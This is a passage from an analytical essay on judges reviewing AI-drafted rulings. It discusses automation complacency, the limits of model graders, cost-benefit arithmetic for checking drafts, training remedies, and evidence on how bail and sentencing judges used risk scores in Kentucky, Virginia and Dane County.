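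A real provision can also mislead if it comes from the wrong year. In one Thai case, a woman died in or before 2014 without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law at the time did not include siblings, whom Parliament added later. The same model answered correctly with the old text and wrongly with the current one, though the section number was identical.

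Some of the 8% to 28% of disagreements may be defensible readings of the law. Other models did the grading, after calibration against human examiners. Results also vary by country and task. In *GPBam* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100 on German public-law exam cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67, and the third-best of 32 models scored 44.

A correct result does not guarantee sound reasoning, or the reverse. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to decide 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Detailed instructions from a legal expert raised law students' ratings of how fully the model reasoned from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But the model's agreement with the court fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case, and answering "violation" every time would also have scored 77%. The researchers call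 the reasoning structurally complete but shallow, which seems harsh given the students' ratings. A court would learn very little from results like these if it measured only how often a tool picks the winner.

### Persuasive text and explanations

A judge who reads a wrong but well-written argument may come to believe it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with a person or a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The models moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In the last experiment, a model was more than three times as effective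 as professional fundraisers at getting people to give money to a charity.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. More worryingly, participants could barely tell good information from bad. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

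These participants were members of the public in paid online studies, giving opinions on policy, and nobody argued the other side. A judge has legal training, two opposing briefs and a duty to give reasons, and reads a draft instead of chatting with a model told to persuade. These differences should help, but knowledge gave only modest protection in the experiments. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that doesn't help a judge who signs the same evening. The size of the effect probably does not carry over to courts. The finding about volume is still a good reason to reduce a draft to four lines before deciding whether it is convincing, because ten weak reasons may feel stronger than a single good one.

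A tool's explanation may not expose its mistakes. In the ingredient experiment, explanations protected people from wrong suggestions less well than making them answer first or wait. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Neither experiment tested explanations of legal rulings, so the evidence is indirect. An explanation probably helps when it points to something the reader can look up, such as a page or a subsection, and the reader looks it up. It cannot help much with omissions. The forklift draft explains every step from the two-year rule to the dismissal, and each step is correct, but the explanation does not show what the draft leaves out.

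### Asking a second model

As with citations, a problem that a second model flags in an argument is worth following up, but finding no problem is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the three Polish judgments, along with the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded them 88, 90 and 85 points, while the examiners had given them 37, 30 and 8. For legal provisions, it gave each text 28 out of 30, while the examiners gave each one zero.

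Graders newer than GPT-4o also have trouble with realistic cases. Han and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.5 as their automatic grader. Its scores followed lawyers' scores closely on exam answers (a correlation of 0.91), where it had a reference answer, but only loosely on analyses of real cases (0.31). *Magis-Bench* (Pires and Bonás, 2026) reports that no model reached 70% on Brazilian exams for judges, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason, since four models did the marking.

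Asking a model several times does not solve the problem, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faulty arguments. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the misses have a correlation of 0.7, both miss about 15% (0.2² + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the second check adds very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 when one model graded the same answers repeatedly. With the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Panels that mixed different companies' models also did worse than independent graders would have. Those were general tasks and mostly modest models, but in the legal example, GPT-4.1 would also have made the same mistake about the Wyoming rule in all five votes.

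A second model may also rely on whatever summary it receives. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to spot answers that cited an internet technical standard after a newer one had replaced it. Given only the two documents' titles, dates and abstracts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such answers. When the researchers added a register that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, Gemini caught only one. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to nine, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to nine. Warning the models that the register might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also led to some false alarms. A legal citator that has missed an amendment could plausibly mislead a model in the same way.

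Chambers can get more from a second model by asking it to work from the case materials than by asking it whether the draft is right. In the driver's case, a clerk could give it the statute, both briefs and the exhibits, without the draft, and ask for every exception to the two-year deadline and every document that bears on each. A person could check the resulting list in minutes, and it would probably include section 12(2). The two models may still miss the same things, but the second model's answer would not be based on the first one's account of the case.

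### When checking makes rulings worse

All of this assumes that checking improves the result, but a judge can also mistake a sound draft for a faulty one. Suppose that a tool produces 2,000 drafts, of which 1,900 (95%) are sound and 100 are faulty. The judge corrects half of the faulty drafts, a gain of 50, but wrongly overturns 5% of the sound ones, a loss of 95. The number of correct rulings falls from 1,900 to 1,855, and accuracy from 95% to 92.75%. With the same 50 corrections, the judge would break even if 50 of the sound drafts, or about 2.6%, were wrongly overturned.

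Suppose a tool is right with probability *a* and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors. Checking then raises accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly overturns less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a* of the sound drafts. This limit falls as the tool improves. If the reviewer corrects half the errors, the limit is 12.5% for a tool that is right 80% of the time and about 0.5% for one that is right 99% of the time.

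Nobody has measured these rates for judges reviewing AI drafts. The closest field evidence, on judges who override risk scores, is discussed later. The experiment with 61 judges makes the worry credible, though those judges were deciding alone and not reviewing anything. A court can reduce the danger by having reviewers go back to the statute and the record before they act on an objection and change a result. Suppose this second look removes 76 of the 95 mistaken objections, but also five of the 50 good ones. The court then issues 1,926 correct rulings out of 2,000, or 96.3%, which is better than the tool alone.

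Defenders of human review can also reply that a judge owes the parties more than a correct decision. Under *Morgan*, the person who decides must consider the evidence, and Posner and Saran note that a judge must also explain the decision to the litigants.

The reply is sound, but it only justifies reading and understanding the draft, not overturning it on a hunch. In the first calculation, 45 more cases end wrongly because a person was involved, and that involvement would be little comfort to the parties who lost them. The judge can meet both obligations by reviewing every draft fully and changing a result only for a reason they can point to, such as a subsection, a page of the record or a step that does not follow. Section 12(2) and the September email are clearly reasons of this kind.

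The arithmetic also depends on there being a right answer, and the law does not always supply one. When a statute requires the judge to decide what is reasonable, or which state has the most significant relationship to an accident, the judge's own evaluation is part of the legal test. A judge who departs from a draft on such a question, for stated reasons that the law allows, is not necessarily making an error, even if a benchmark would score it as one.

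## Why the hundredth draft gets less checking than the first

A judge can easily justify spending an hour testing a draft's argument when the tool is new. After ninety-nine drafts without a known mistake, that hour seems wasted, and the judge in the overtime case still has eleven other rulings to finish. At least four mechanisms could lead that judge to check less, or to check for just as long and catch less. Each leads to different predictions, so a court that wants judges to keep checking needs to know which of them is at work.

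| Mechanism | In chambers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | Each good draft raises the judge's opinion of the tool | Checking falls over a run of good drafts and recovers after the judge discovers a mistake |
| Divided attention | The draft competes with hearings and other rulings | Checking falls on busy days, even with a new tool, and holds up when reviewing is the only task |
| Rarity of errors | The judge keeps looking but almost never finds anything | The judge misses a larger share of the errors as errors become rarer |
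| Familiarity | The same sentence about the two-year deadline appears in ruling after ruling | Repeated statements feel truer, even false ones, while new statements do not |

### Steady machines and busy people

Much of what psychologists know about complacency comes from studies of people monitoring instruments. In the best-known experiment, 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. When the computer missed a fault, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. For half of the people, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that people caught 82% of the faults the computer missed when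 its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant.

In an earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) found no significant difference between the two groups in the first ten minutes, but a significant one in each of the eleven later blocks. People with the variable computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the rate stayed low for people with the constant one. The constant computer therefore seems to have kept people from learning to monitor well, rather than worn down a good habit. If the same is true in chambers, the first few weeks with a tool matter most.

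Whether the constant computer caught 14 faults or 9 made no detectable difference, but each of those subgroups had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. When the computer stopped correcting faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked with the constant computer improved but never caught up with the others.

Workload matters as well. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, recount that the computer's reliability affected how people monitored the gauges only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. They also note that moving attention away from a reliable machine may be rational, since the other tasks need it more. Complacency persisted even when researchers put the gauges in the middle of the screen, so the cause is probably not just where people are looking.

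Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. These findings are discouraging for courts that rely mainly on written reminders to judges to stay alert.

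The comparison with courts has limits. A fault on a gauge disappears after ten seconds, but a draft remains available, and a judge can read it without doing other work at the same time. The experiments suggest that such a judge would do much better than one who reads drafts between hearings. They provide less evidence about a judge who has time to check but no longer sees the point of checking.

### Experience of failure

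Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether having seen an automated aid fail helps people check it. Twenty-four people ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis against the relevant readings before accepting it, and the researchers recorded which readings they opened. Some participants had seen wrong diagnoses during training, while the others had only heard that the aid could be wrong. Late in the experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

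*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in the 2008 experiment followed the wrong diagnosis, as did 75% in a related one. Those who followed it had generally not checked enough of the readings. People who had never seen the aid fail checked less than those who had, which fits learned trust. This also qualifies the gloomy conclusion of the 2010 review, because experience of failure reduced complacency, though it did not eliminate it.

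Manzey and colleagues also found that failures changed people's behaviour more than good experiences did. A judge who finds one invented quotation will probably check the next few drafts carefully. But a few people in these experiments opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The researchers suggest that some of them discounted the contradictory reading and that others looked at it without taking it in. A record of which pages a judge opened would not reveal either problem. The judge could open page 41 of the deposition, where the payroll manager admits knowing about the unpaid hours, and see only what the draft said was there.

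### When errors are rare

Better tools may make people try less hard. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each, with help from AI systems that varied in quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the weaker AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

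A drafting tool that is right much more often could still lead to more correct rulings, even if judges paid less attention to it, so the experiment doesn't show that courts should buy bad tools. It also compared different recruiters using different systems, not the same recruiters before and after an upgrade. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the final ruling improves as much as the draft does.

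People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects, a simplified version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by the same laboratory suggests that they had become readier to answer "nothing there", and that their eyesight was no worse.

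Reading a ruling takes much longer than glancing at a picture, and nobody has shown that the same percentages apply. But if something similar happens, a judge could spend the usual half hour on every draft and still catch a shrinking share of the errors as the tool improves, and timesheets would not reveal the decline.

### Sentences that come back

Repetition can also make a statement more believable. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate whether 60 statements were true, on three occasions two weeks apart. The students' belief in the statements repeated each time rose, whether those statements were true or false, while their belief in new statements did not. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the right answer.

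Suppose a hundred workers sue the storage company, and every draft includes the claim that the wage deadline is "strict and without exception". The earlier draft supported this claim with a case about an unpaid invoice. By the third ruling, the claim may sound like settled law to the judge. But because one tool wrote all the drafts, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who had researched the point separately.

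This effect is usually small, and the experiments used trivia, not legal rules that participants could look up. Most of it probably also comes from the first few repetitions. Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second encounter raised belief the most, with later ones adding less and less. Familiarity could therefore help explain why a judge reads the third draft less critically than the first, but it explains little of any difference between the fiftieth and the hundredth.

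### What users of language models do

Research on language models has mostly measured whether people accept wrong answers, not whether they check them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and classifies only six as examining checking. None of the 18 involved judges. The reviewers also warn that researchers sometimes rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour instead of observing it.

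A few experiments have recorded what people opened to check an AI's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, half of them wrong, and tracked the web pages they visited. 82 people opened at least one non-AI page for every question, while 63 opened none for any question. Neither the correctness of the chatbot's answer nor the order of the questions significantly affected whether people opened such a page. People with more trust in chatbots checked less. The chatbot linked to its sources, but those links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited.

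On this evidence, whether people check depends more on their habits than on the answer in front of them. A court's average could hide some judges who check everything and others who check nothing. But six questions are far too few to test for a decline over a hundred, and people who agree to install tracking software may not be typical. Opening ordinary web pages also did not make people more accurate, perhaps because many stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot.

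A tool's design can change how much people check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with a language model's answers, links and a search box. People who saw the answers without any measure of uncertainty clicked a link for about 56% of the questions. People who also saw how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning clicked for 32%, and were no more accurate. The size of the drop is doubtful, because the paper also reports that people in this second group clicked for 12% of questions when the model was right and 20% when it was wrong, and those rates cannot average 32%. Still, a court should not assume that judges will check the sources because a tool shows the model's uncertainty.

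*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) provides the most direct observation of a decline in checking. It studied people who planned tasks with several language-model agents. They often checked intermediate results early in the session but checked less in the second half, when they were tired and hurrying to finish. Their trust averaged 3.6 out of 7 beforehand and 5.5 during the task, although the first figure was for language models in general and the second for this system. Trust and fatigue changed together, so the study cannot show which of them reduced the checking.

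Other experiments record only people's final answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. When people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 80% of the time. People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right on puzzles where it was set to be right and 32% where it was set to be wrong.

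In another of the experiments, some participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who got neither the bonus nor the feedback. This suggests that surrender depends partly on motivation and information, though the experiment could not separate the two. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a weaker result from a different study, which used a model that was usually wrong. Payment alone raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% accuracy of people who had no AI.

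Puzzles with seven items cannot show what happens after months of use. A person who follows a wrong answer may also have thought hard about it first. Judges seldom get the kind of feedback that helped here, because nobody tells them the same evening that the draft they signed was wrong.

Surveys suggest that many people do not check AI output, though these surveys rely on self-reports. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI content and another in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), 12% of students reported no verification on individual assignments, compared with 33% on team projects. The paper also describes this as a rise of 25 percentage points, which does not match those figures, so the exact size is uncertain. On the first team project, 61% reported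 no verification, but the students checked more on the next two, so checking did not steadily decline. The difference between individual and team work still matters for chambers, where several people may handle the same draft.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is not evidence that people check less the longer they use AI. The researchers surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. In the third survey, people's accuracy and their confidence that they could prove an answer correct both fell as the problems got harder. This comparison is between easy and hard problems within one survey, so it doesn't show a change over time. The researchers ran no statistical tests, and the groups were small and partly made up of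 different people.

No published study appears to have followed judges through a long series of AI drafts and recorded how much they checked. The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT lasted long enough, but its results don't include how often judges clicked on sources. The nearest field evidence comes from American judges who saw computer-generated risk scores for years, but a score is much quicker to read than a draft. The claim that a judge's hundredth check will be weaker than the first is therefore an inference from research on cockpit instruments, recruiters and paid volunteers. It is plausible because several kinds of evidence support it, but nobody knows how large the decline would be or when it would start.

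### Why stopping can look reasonable

Even a judge who is neither tired nor biased may stop checking. If the tool has been right every time so far, the next check will probably find nothing, and the judge could spend the half hour it would take on another case.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the judge starts with no idea how often the tool produces a bad draft, and treats every error rate *p* between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* drafts in a row are all good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After seeing *n* good drafts, the judge should weight each possible rate by that chance. The expected error rate is then

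∫*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. It is 50% before the first draft, about 8% after ten good ones and 1% after 98.

Now suppose that a check takes *c* hours and catches a share *d* of bad drafts, and that each bad ruling that goes out costs *L* hours. The next check saves *d* × *L*/(*n* + 2) hours on average, so it is worth doing while

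*d* × *L*/(*n* + 2) > *c*.

If a check takes 30 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error wastes 40 hours, then checking the next draft after *n* clean ones saves an expected 32/(*n* + 2) hours. That falls to half an hour when *n* reaches 62, so from then on checking takes at least as much time as it is expected to save.

But after 62 clean drafts, the judge still knows rather little about the tool. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/63), or about 4.6%. If the true rate were that high, each half-hour check would save an hour and a half on average. Checking saves more time than it takes whenever the true rate is above 1.6%, and there is still a 37% chance that it is.

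The stopping point also depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Assumption | Checking stops paying after |
|---|---|
| 30-minute check, 80% catch rate, 40-hour loss | 62 clean drafts |
| The full citation and record check, at 6.5 hours | 3 |
| The judge counts only four hours of their own rework | 5 |
| The judge expects 5% of drafts to be bad from the start | 44 |
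| The catch rate falls to 70% | 54 |
| The loss counts ten times as much, because litigants bear it | 638 |

The 5% row assumes that the judge starts out as confident as 18 clean drafts would make them. That is more realistic than expecting half of all drafts to be bad, and it makes stopping reasonable sooner. The row with the 70% catch rate shows what could happen if judges catch fewer errors because errors are rare. Each check would then be worth less, giving a judge who already trusts the drafts another reason to stop checking.

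The biggest difference is between the two rows about who bears the loss. A judge who considers only the trouble of redoing a ruling would stop checking after five drafts. If the worker's lost wages and the cost of an appeal bring the loss to 400 hours, ten times the 40 in the first row, the same judge should check 638. The judge spends half an hour of their evening on the check, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on people the judge may never see again. This matters even for an unselfish judge, who always gives up the time immediately but usually doesn't see the harm.

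### What is wrong with the calculation

The formula assumes that all *n* drafts were good, but the judge knows this only about drafts that somebody checked properly. Suppose the judge checked 20 drafts, found nothing wrong and signed the next 80 without checking. Then *n* is 20, not 100, so the expected error rate is 4.5% instead of 1%, and the next half-hour check is worth almost an hour and a half. Eighty rulings without a complaint add very little evidence, because the losing parties may not have noticed a mistake.

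Weak checks cause a similar problem. If skimming catches only one bad draft in ten, and the judge skims 62 drafts and finds nothing wrong, the expected error rate is still about 15%. A good record is also direct evidence only about the kinds of error the check could have found. If the clerk looked only at the citations, 62 drafts with perfect citations give no direct evidence about omitted exceptions.

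The tool may also change. When a vendor replaces the underlying model, the tool's past record describes a different product. The new version may well be better on average, but it can fail where the old one did not, and the judge may not know about the change.

The cases may also change. Suppose that 50 of the 62 clean drafts dealt with late wage claims and 12 with child custody. If the judge can learn little about one kind of case from the other, the expected error rate for the next custody draft is 1 in 14, or 7%, and a half-hour check has an expected benefit of more than two hours. A judge who relied on the combined record of 62 clean drafts would stop checking when checks were most useful.

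The formula leaves out another benefit of checking. A check can catch an error in the current draft, but it also shows whether the tool is still reliable. If the judge finds a mistake in the 63rd draft, checking the next ones becomes worthwhile again, but a judge who has stopped checking would not find it. This is a reason to keep checking somewhat past the point where the chance of catching an error in a single draft justifies the effort, or at least to check occasionally after that.

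The calculation applies only to looking for errors, which is one part of what a judge does with a draft. Someone could accept that the 63rd citation check is a poor use of half an hour and still object strongly to a judge who signs the 63rd ruling without reading the worker's brief.

### Remedies

Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, so the most direct remedy is to protect time for review. A court could schedule review like a hearing, with no other work during that time, and limit how many drafts one person reviews in a sitting. This is expensive and reduces the savings expected from the tool, but it has better experimental support than reminders to be careful.

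Some evidence also supports alternating between the tool and manual work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the flight simulator again and had some people watch the gauges for ten minutes without the computer's help. Afterwards, they caught more of the computer's failures than people who had used it throughout. In chambers, a clerk could write every tenth ruling from the sources, without the tool. In the earlier example, the tool saved three and a half hours per ruling even after a full check, so this would add an average of 21 minutes per ruling. It would also remind the clerk what a complete search looks like. However, the simulator experiment measured the benefit over minutes, and nobody knows whether it would last through the nine rulings before the next manual one.

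Rotating the reviewers is less certain to help. A clerk new to the tool has not yet learned to trust it and has not read the same paragraph fifty times. But the clerk may know less about wage law, and adding people can make each feel less responsible, as the students' team projects suggest. If chambers rotates reviewers, it should name one person for each task, such as reading page 41.

Checks could also vary from draft to draft. Besides the usual review, a random draw could assign each draft one extra, more demanding task, such as rereading the whole statute for exceptions or following one disputed fact through every exhibit. The reviewer would then regularly look in places where the routine check finds nothing. No experiment in this research tested the idea. People monitored better when the machine's reliability varied, but that does not show that varying the check has the same effect.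 A ten-minute task would add little time, and it would help keep reviewers from treating a good record on citations as evidence that the drafts leave nothing out.

Practice with failures has the strongest support, since it reduced complacency in the 2008 experiment. It may also help with rare errors, because Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice, with many targets and full feedback, helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again. A chambers could keep its own collection of bad drafts, have each new clerk find the mistakes before seeing the answers, and repeat this every few months. A court can also plant errors in drafts under live review and count how many of the errors reviewers catch, as long as it removes them afterwards.

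The examples should resemble the errors that matter. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence for them was limited. A clerk who practises only on drafts that cite invented cases will learn to look up cases, but may not learn to notice a missing exception. The collection should include drafts like the forklift ruling, in which every citation is right and the exception is missing. It should also include some sound drafts, because reviewers who expect a mistake every time may start to change rulings that were right.

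## What years of pretrial risk scores show about judges and repeated recommendations

American bail hearings are a good place to study whether judges defer more to a machine the longer they use it. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused may go home before trial, and whether they must first deposit money with the court (money bail, or cash bail). In many courts, the judge receives a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The scores in these studies come from fixed formulas that add up points for facts such as earlier convictions, not from language models.

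Kentucky has used a pretrial risk score since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). In one set of Kentucky data from 2011 to 2013, 114 judges made nearly all the bail decisions, more than a thousand each on average. No court has a comparable record for AI drafts.

### Kentucky's judges went back to old habits

For decades, Kentucky's judges could choose whether to consider the risk score. In June 2011, House Bill 463 required them to consider it and recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the procedure. A court officer interviewed the arrested person, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge decided in a few minutes and could reject the recommendation by giving a reason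 as brief as "flight risk."

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson explained that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

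The effect on who left jail was smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that releases rose by 4 percentage points, compared with 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. More people also missed court dates or committed crimes before trial. The American Constitution Society (2018), which published their brief, reports that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of defendants with low or moderate scores, and so rejected the recommendation in most of these cases.

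This is nearly the opposite of growing deference. But Kentucky changed its scoring system in mid-2013, and the 2011 law made many other changes to criminal justice, so this isn't a clean test. Less deference also doesn't mean more careful thought. A judge who has gone back to requiring money bail from most people may give each case no more attention than one who always follows the score.

### The effect of advice alone

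A risk score such as "moderate risk" is a prediction, while a recommendation such as "release without money bail" also depends on how much risk the state is willing to accept. Kentucky's legislature accepted a lot of risk by setting the cutoff at 14 points. About 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. A cutoff of 4 would have matched the judges' practice.

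Most judges were already hearing the risk level before the 2011 law added a recommendation, so Albright used the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level. The study covers about 131,000 cases and compares low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Among defendants close to the cutoff, the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. The recommendation gave judges almost no new information about these people, since any judge could see that they were low-risk.

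Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released person committed a crime, the judge could point out that the law had recommended release. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because judges may instead have felt they should do what the legislature asked. The data end in June 2013, so they can't show whether the effect lasted.

Judges applied the same advice unevenly. In a 2023 version of the analysis, lenient decisions rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants with low or moderate scores, but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received similar treatment before the law. About three-quarters of the gap disappeared once Albright's analysis allowed for differences in how each judge responded to the law, so most of it came from differences between judges, who generally stay in one county. Judges who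 saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. Esthappan (2025) notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that earlier qualitative studies also found uneven use of the scores. A statewide average can therefore fail to show that some judges follow a tool closely while others ignore it.

### Virginia's judges had their own reasons

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

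The scores influenced judges, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of custody, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. Total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Many of the departures favored young defendants. Young defendants tend to get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges have long been lenient with young people because they consider them less blameworthy. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such systematic departures as a sign that judges were pursuing other objectives.

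A court that counted all these departures as mistakes would be assuming that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime. But some departures were much harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same high scores. An override rate doesn't distinguish this kind of leniency from leniency towards teenagers.

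### A randomised trial in Dane County

In the Kentucky and Virginia studies, researchers had to infer what judges would have done without a recommendation. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, could observe this directly because they calculated a score for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula combines these estimates into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money.

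Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Score hidden from the judge (943 cases) | Score shown to the judge (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
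| Judge chose a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge required cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the score increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. The true effect could be slightly larger, because a judge who sees the score in half the cases may learn which factors lead to a favorable score and apply that to the other cases. Overall use of cash bail hardly changed, so the score seems to have affected which defendants had to pay bail more than how many did.

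It is harder to establish whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person who had to pay would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers define a mistake as either choosing a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. The court can count the mistaken signature bonds. The number of mistaken cash decisions equals the number of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond, minus those who received one and did behave well. The number who would have behaved well is unknown, but random selection makes their share about the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one half's error rate from the other's.

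Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions; the difference was close to zero. Following the score every time would have made them worse, at least for missed court dates and violent crime. One reason is that the tool was harsher, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. Following it would have meant requiring money from more people who did not need the incentive. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results, but that model is at least two years old.

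A trial of this size could have missed a small gain or loss, and its figures combine all the cases, so they don't show whether the judge's agreement grew over time. Unlike most of this research, the trial does measure how often a judge agrees with a machine whose answer the judge has not seen.

### Most overrides made predictions worse

Economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied what happens when bail judges override an algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they tested whether the algorithm would have chosen a 70% with fewer people who went on to miss court or commit crimes. The judge had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But courts assign defendants to judges more or less by chance, so the economists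 could estimate the missing outcomes using similar defendants whom other judges had released.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. Albright gives an example of such a reaction from the same research, in which judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

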